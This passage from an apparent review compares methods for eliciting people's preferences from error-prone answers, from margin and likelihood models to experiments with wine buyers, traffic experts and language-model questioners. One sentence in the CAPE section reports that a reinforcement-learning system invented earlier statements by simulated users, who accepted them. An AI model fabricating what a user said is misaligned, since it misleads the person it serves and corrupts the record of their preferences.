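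Chen and Liu use maximum likelihood when even the shape of the utility function is unknown. They require only that utility rises with money, rises more slowly as the amount grows, and never rises faster than a set limit. These restrictions partly replace a prior by ruling out some functions before any questions are answered. Since the answers depend only on the utilities of payoffs that appear in the questions, a function made of straight segments between those payoffs can fit them as well as any other.

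Chen and Liu estimate the utilities and the noise s together. The likelihood contains utilities divided by s, so they treat each ratio as a single unknown, which makes the task a convex program in which any local optimum is also global. The utility of the best payoff is 1 by convention, so if its fitted ratio is 4, s must be 0.25. They chose this approach partly because computing a posterior over all possible utility functions is difficult. However, they analyse answers already collected and don't choose the next question.

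### Leaving a margin

Maximum-margin methods look for weights that agree with each answer by as wide a margin as possible. SetMargin requires the chosen option to beat the other by at least μ, but lets each answer fall short by some slack, at a penalty. If μ is 0.5 and a user mistakenly chooses ham over duck when the true weights favour duck by 2 points, that answer needs a slack of 2.5. The penalty grows in proportion to the slack, much as the logistic penalty does for large contradictions. The 2017 paper *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* describes SetMargin as a max-margin approximation of Bayesian methods, and this similarity supports that description.

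SetMargin searches for two weight vectors and two options together. Each option must score well under its own vector and beat the other by at least the margin, and these two options become the next question. It can construct unlisted options, such as new combinations of computer parts, but Defresne and colleagues note that it handles only yes-or-no attributes.

Teso and colleagues found that SetMargin's recommendations were as good as those of the three Bayesian methods when all the weights mattered, and took much less time. When 80% of the weights were zero, it also needed fewer questions, because it penalises large weights and so tends to set unimportant ones to zero. The Bayesian methods had no prior that favoured zeros, so this result shows the value of a suitable assumption about preferences more than a weakness of Bayes' rule.

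### Which method suits which problem?

If mistakes are very rare and the decision maker needs a firm limit on her loss, the robust approach is still the best choice. For a fixed list of options and quick questions, mistake counting is a good default, as long as fewer than about 15% of answers are wrong and close comparisons are not much less reliable than easy ones. Possibilistic elicitation is most useful when people can say how sure they are of each answer, or when an analyst can discuss contradictions with them.

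Maximum likelihood suits problems with dozens of answers, especially when the options are too numerous to list or the utility function has no known formula. Maximum-margin learning is worth considering when the options are built from yes-or-no parts and only a few of the parts matter.

Bayesian updating has the clearest advantage when there are few answers, when data from other people provide a good prior, or when the procedure must decide whether another question is worth the effort. A procedure can't make that decision from a count of mistakes alone, because the count isn't measured in utility. But it could count mistakes during the interview, use an estimated error rate to turn the counts into probabilities, and stop when the expected loss is small enough.

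## How does it work with real people and in ordinary language?

A simulated decision maker has true weights from the start, errs at a rate the researcher sets, and never gets bored. Real people differ in all these respects, and researchers can't check a recommendation against their true weights. Experiments with people therefore need another way to judge recommendations, such as what participants choose when a prize is at stake or how satisfied they say they are.

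### Do adaptive questions work better with people?

*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* includes a large test with 2,255 subscribers to wine newsletters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each question showed four wines that differed in closure, type, origin, winery and price. Everyone answered two sets of questions, and a different method designed the first ten questions in each set. Afterwards each person ranked six cases of wine, with a 1 in 200 chance of winning one of them. (For legal reasons the Australians couldn't win, so their rankings were hypothetical.)

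The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings for four ways of estimating the weights.

| How the weights were estimated | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Every answer treated as true | 0.350 |
| Allowing for errors | 0.366 |
| Every answer treated as true, with a prior from other people | 0.361 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.411 |

Hierarchical Bayes allows for errors and estimates everyone's weights together, so each person's estimate also uses the rest of the group's answers. Its lead is unsurprising, because ten answers had to determine 15 free weights. Allowing for errors alone raised the correlation only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

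Because of a programming error, 204 Australians answered one set of adaptive questions that allowed for mistakes and one that didn't, so the two could be compared directly. Answers to the first set predicted their rankings better, but the sample was too small for the difference to be significant. In simulations, the error-tolerant questions had been at least as good in all 16 conditions and significantly better in nine. *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, by Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues, reports a clearer result from an online experiment with 500 people, in which adaptive questionnaires designed to withstand errors did better than existing methods.

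Economists have used the same idea to measure attitudes to risk and delay. Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (*Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, 2013) chose each question to be as informative as possible given the person's earlier answers. They compared this with price lists, in which one of two alternatives improves from row to row and people say at which row they would switch to it.

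| | Adaptive questions | Price lists | Accuracy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 125 people, 16 choices | 128 people, 35 rows | Adaptive better | About the same |
| Delay | 150 people, 20 choices | 146 people, 75 choices | About the same | Adaptive faster |

For risk, accuracy meant predicting how much people had said they would pay for eight other gambles. For delay, it meant predicting which sooner and later payments they had said were equally good. The adaptive interviews took about three minutes on average.

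The adaptive questions may not account for all of the advantage for risk. In that comparison, Toubia and colleagues used lists whose switching points translate directly into estimates, but they analyzed the adaptive answers with hierarchical Bayes. For delay, they used hierarchical Bayes for both groups, and the adaptive questions saved time without improving accuracy.

Adaptive questions can also give people a reason to answer dishonestly. One participant in 100 received something they had chosen, so a participant might misreport early preferences to get more generous choices later. One remedy is to base the payment on a question fixed in advance and ask it at the end if it hasn't already come up.

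*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* takes a similar approach. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those of established methods. The paper also reports more accurate and more stable estimates of individuals' attitudes to risk and delay.

### How often do people contradict themselves?

In the delay experiment, the fitted logistic model implies that people choose the worse of two payments 26% of the time when the payments' values, after discounting for delay, differ by $1, and 4% of the time when they differ by $3. This supports response models in which close choices are less reliable, although the calculation assumes the logistic form and doesn't test it against the alternatives.

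People also make mistakes unrelated to how close a choice is. In the risk experiment, 17 of the 270 people named at least one price that made no sense, either zero for a gamble that could only win money or more than the gamble's largest prize. Toubia and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. A procedure in everyday use would have to make recommendations for such people too, which is a reason for the response model to allow for occasional careless answers.

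Chen and Liu's figure of 75–85% agreement between repeated risky choices is still the most direct measure of inconsistency, but it may not apply to choices between sandwiches or wines.

### Ranking or comparing two at a time?

*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compared pairwise questions with ranking. In the pairwise version, the person compares the winner of each comparison with a new option. In the ranking version, all the options seen so far stay on the screen, and the person inserts each new one into the list. In a third version, the person picks a single best option and sorts options into two groups, better and worse.

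The researchers recruited 50 people online to choose among job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. Participants answered according to a written description of someone else's preferences, so the researchers could calculate the utility of every job. Each person had one minute to use each method.

People answered about 15 pairwise questions in that minute, but only 8 to 10 ranking or grouping questions. All three methods reached similar utility. Participants most often chose ranking as the method they would want for a real decision, though slightly more of them found it too much effort. They liked grouping least. More people felt that the pairwise version had understood their preferences.

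Ranking did clearly better than pairwise questions in simulations, possibly because the simulated user judged every option again in each round, with new errors, so each ranking provided new evidence about all the earlier options. A real person who inserts a tenth job into a list of nine probably looks closely at only a few neighbours and keeps the rest in the same order.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the system for their own work. They had to choose among 75 traffic-light settings, which differed on 11 measures of delays and queues, and could stop whenever they were satisfied.

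| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time for pairwise | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Time for ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking to pairwise comparison because it made the settings easier to compare. They arrived at the same setting by ranking but at different ones by pairwise comparison, so at least one of them must have ended up with two different "best" settings within about ten minutes. Each expert finished faster with whichever method they used second, perhaps because they had worked out what they wanted while using the first.

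### Using stated confidence

A procedure can ask people how sure they are instead of assuming the same noise for every answer. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), Zhang, Dao and colleagues tried this with 13 people choosing how a game controller should vibrate. Each person compared 40 pairs of vibrations and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The procedure modelled utility with a Gaussian process and chose each pair for its information gain.

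The confidence rating sets the noise level in a probit model. The table shows the resulting chance of error when two vibrations differ by 1 on the model's utility scale. These figures leave out a small constant for other sources of noise.

| Confidence | Noise (standard deviation) | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 46% |
| 2 | 3.35 | 38% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.01 | almost 0% |

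An answer with a confidence of 1 barely changes the beliefs, while one with a confidence of 5 is treated as almost certainly right. This is risky for people who are often confident but wrong, because a confident mistake does nearly as much damage as it would under the robust approach. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one scale may not suit everyone and suggest calibrating it for each person.

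The model also doesn't use all the information in a low confidence rating. People are often unsure because two options are nearly tied, and a near-tie is useful evidence about the weights. In the researchers' simulation, confidence was proportional to the utility gap, but the procedure used it only as a measure of the answer's reliability.

After the 40 comparisons, each person made four more choices, and the model predicted 48 of the 52 correctly (92.3%). Most were easy to predict, since three of the four paired the model's top choice with the worst or a middling vibration. The participants then used sliders to create their own favourite vibrations. The learned preferences were broadly right but imprecise, since the model ranked a person's best one above 81% of all possible vibrations on average, compared with 50% for a random vibration.

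Participants rated their satisfaction with the recommendation 6.5 out of 7 and the workload 3.7 out of 20. The comparisons took just under 13 minutes. Everyone used the same method, so the study can't show whether adaptive questions or confidence ratings made a difference.

### Are there fixed weights to find?

If people partly construct their preferences while answering, some inconsistent answers aren't errors, because they had no earlier preference for those answers to contradict.

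Query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed in 2007, is one account of how this happens. People judge an option by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what is good about it and what is bad. The first question brings more reasons to mind than later ones, partly because the early answers interfere with the later ones. This could explain why people usually demand more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it. On a scale from −1 (all reasons for a low value come first) to 1 (all reasons for a high value come first), sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told people to consider the reasons in reverse order, the price gap shrank or disappeared.

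An elicitation interview might have a similar effect. If the first question contrasts a cheap sandwich with an expensive one, the decision maker may think about price for the rest of the interview. Her later answers could then be consistent with each other and still depend on that first question. Adaptive questions might make this worse, because an early mistaken answer changes which questions follow, and those questions could shape her preferences. The experiments above were not designed to measure this.

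They do provide some evidence against the strongest version of the objection. In the risk experiment, people named their prices before the main questions began. If the questions had created the preferences, the answers could not have predicted those prices. The stable estimates reported for DOSE also suggest that something lasts from one occasion to another. But the Amsterdam experts show that the method of asking can change the result even for professionals choosing in their own field. Johnson worked on both query theory and the 2013 experiments, so he evidently considers the two ideas compatible.

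One reply to the objection is to let the weights change over time. Suppose the sandwich eater's answers have a constant 20% error rate, and before each new question there is a 5% chance that her weights have changed to a fresh draw from the prior. After ten answers of "duck rather than ham", the probability that duck is best levels off at 98.8%. If her taste then changes and she says "ham" three times, the probability falls to 20%. With fixed weights, that drop would take 11 such answers. The disadvantages are that the procedure can never become more than 98.8% certain from these answers, and that a few mistakes in a row look like a change of mind.

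This model treats changes as random, so it doesn't correct for questions that shift everyone's answers in the same direction. A researcher could detect this shift by giving similar people different opening questions and comparing the results.

Systems can also let people revise their answers. In the ranking version of Zintgraf and colleagues' system, people could move earlier options up or down at any time. When the new order contradicted the old one, the procedure kept both comparisons, and removing the old ones made no significant difference. But if a person has deliberately corrected an answer, replacing it makes more sense than treating the two as equally good evidence.

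The most thorough reply is to accept that elicitation helps people form a view. It may present trade-offs they had never considered, and a preference formed that way can be better informed than the one they started with. But this makes success harder to measure, because agreement with earlier preferences is no longer the aim, and satisfaction straight after the interview may only show that the person has been persuaded. The evidence would be stronger if a second interview with different questions led to the same recommendation, or if the person was still content with the choice months later.

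### Does showing the favourite again bias the answers?

The current solution strategy shows the leading option in question after question, and so does Zintgraf and colleagues' pairwise version. People might come to favour that option because it is familiar or they have already defended it once. They might also tire of it and favour whatever is new. Zintgraf and colleagues didn't test for either effect. The experts' different pairwise results would fit such a bias, but two people are too few to establish it.

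Suppose familiarity makes the leading option seem 1 point better than it is, and errors are logistic with s = 0.91. Someone with a weight of 0.9 on flavour would then choose ham over duck by mistake 25% of the time when ham is the leading option, compared with 10% without the bias. She would still choose duck more often than not, so repeated questions would eventually give the right result.

For someone with a weight of 0.75, duck is only half a point better than ham. She would now choose ham 63% of the time, and repeating the question would increase the procedure's confidence in ham, the wrong choice. The harm is limited because, with enough comparisons between two options, a bias of 1 point can't keep one ahead of another that is more than 1 point better. But the bias also distorts the estimated weights, which matters if the procedure uses them to compare other options.

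A response model can include the bias as an unknown added to the leader's utility. To separate this bias from a real preference, the procedure needs some questions without the leader, or a comparison asked both before and after one of its options takes the lead. Swapping the two options' positions on the screen, as Zhang and colleagues did in their final round, tests only for a preference for one side.

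### When a language model writes the questions

The questions so far compare options on fixed criteria. People often describe what they want in ordinary language instead, and they may care about something outside those criteria. A language model can write questions and interpret answers, but it may be poor at keeping track of what the answers imply. In 2024, Handa et al. and Austin et al. each combined language models with Bayesian question selection, and later systems have built on this.

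Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, let the language model supply the possibilities as well as the questions:

1. The model writes a varied set of descriptions that might fit the person, such as paragraphs about someone's taste in films.
2. For each description, the model estimates how probable the earlier answers would be. The procedure discards any description that makes one of them too improbable, and gives the rest equal probability.
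3. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
4. The procedure calculates the information gain of each question from the model's predicted answers, and asks the best one.

A rule that looked only for unpredictable answers might ask about someone's favourite ice cream, which says nothing about films.

The researchers tested the method mainly on Twenty Questions, with a second language model answering. The table shows how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, identified the target.

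| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply told to ask good questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Most unpredictable answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Information gain, without discarding descriptions | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The third row shows how much the results depend on the beliefs. Without the check in step 2, the model kept proposing targets that contradicted earlier answers, and careful question selection didn't make up for this. Newer models may make this mistake less often.

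In a test on film preferences, the method asked each of 200 simulated users five questions and then recommended ten films. The simulated users rated its recommendations higher than those of the simpler methods, especially when the questions and answers came from different families of models. Because the ratings also came from simulated users, the result shows that one language model can infer the description given to another, but not that people would enjoy the films.

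Step 2 is also less tolerant of errors than the word "Bayesian" suggests. If someone mistakenly says that she dislikes comedies, the procedure may discard every description of a comedy lover, much as the robust approach would. Weighting the descriptions by the probability of the answers would reduce the effect of such a mistake with few extra calculations. But the model already has the answers when it writes the descriptions, so simple weighting would count the same evidence twice.

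### Learning from other people first

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small statistical model to track beliefs about how a new user wants a question answered, for example with formal definitions or with humour. A user may care about only two to four criteria out of 15. If she cares about three, five randomly chosen questions would reveal only one of them on average.

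The method, called CAPE, first learns from complete preference profiles how people's preferences correlate. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of a new user's preferences after each answer. If she says she doesn't want a conversational tone, she probably prefers formality, so the next question might be about formal definitions. After five questions, the method predicts her whole profile, including criteria it never asked about, and a language model writes the response.

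The scores below run from 0 for a response written without any information about preferences to 100 for one written with the full profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise the comparison with reinforcement learning, in which a language model with 8 billion parameters learned by trial and error to ask questions. CAPE, with about 12,000 parameters, beat it by 12 points on average. But using average preferences without asking any questions also beat reinforcement learning, by 7 points, so CAPE's five questions added about 5 points.

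Choosing the questions well accounted for a small part of this. After five questions, adaptive selection had closed 24% of the gap between average preferences and the full profile, while random selection had closed 21%. Without the learned connections between preferences, the questions hardly helped. Similarly, in the wine study, real people's choices were easiest to predict when the estimates also used data from the rest of the group.

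All of CAPE's users were simulated. They gave short answers and didn't change their minds, and Bose and colleagues note that the tests don't cover noisy, inconsistent or evolving preferences. Simulated users can also be too agreeable. When the researchers made them more talkative, the reinforcement-learning system invented earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

*VISTA* (2026) also keeps a probability distribution over a user's values, but chooses each survey question for what it would reveal about the answers the system needs to predict. This partly answers the objection that information gain rewards learning things that don't matter. The procedure can stop earlier for some users than for others, depending on how much their answers have revealed.

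### Letting people correct the conclusions

A procedure can also state its inferences in ordinary language so that people can object to them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this in *From Weights to Words* with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. A language model first listed reasons for choosing one option over another and condensed them into ten criteria, such as emotional depth or humour. Each person then chose between two options 20 times, and the procedure did not use earlier answers to select later pairs.

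Some participants also saw three inferences after each choice, for example that they love action. One group could accept or remove each inference, and another could change its strength. The procedure used these corrections as a prior for the weights and combined this prior with the choices through a logistic response model. The table shows the change in the share of choices predicted correctly, and how people rated the resulting summary of their tastes against one based on their choices alone. Positive ratings mean that people preferred the summary with corrections.

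| | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, accept or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change strength | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, accept or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, change strength | +2.6 | +1.37 |

The corrections helped most after a few choices, when there was little other evidence. But people's approval was a poor guide to accuracy. Those who accepted or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the corrected summary, although it predicted their choices no better. They may simply have recognised their own corrections. This is also a problem when elicitation is meant to help people form a view, because they can endorse a description of themselves that doesn't match how they choose.

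*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) puts the explanation before the questions instead. In its user study, people compared the movements of a robot carrying coffee, and some first read which aspect of the task the robot was uncertain about, such as keeping away from a laptop. Reading this first might make the questions easier to answer, but query theory suggests it could also make people give that aspect more weight. The study can't separate the two effects, because the researchers told participants in advance what the robot should aim for.
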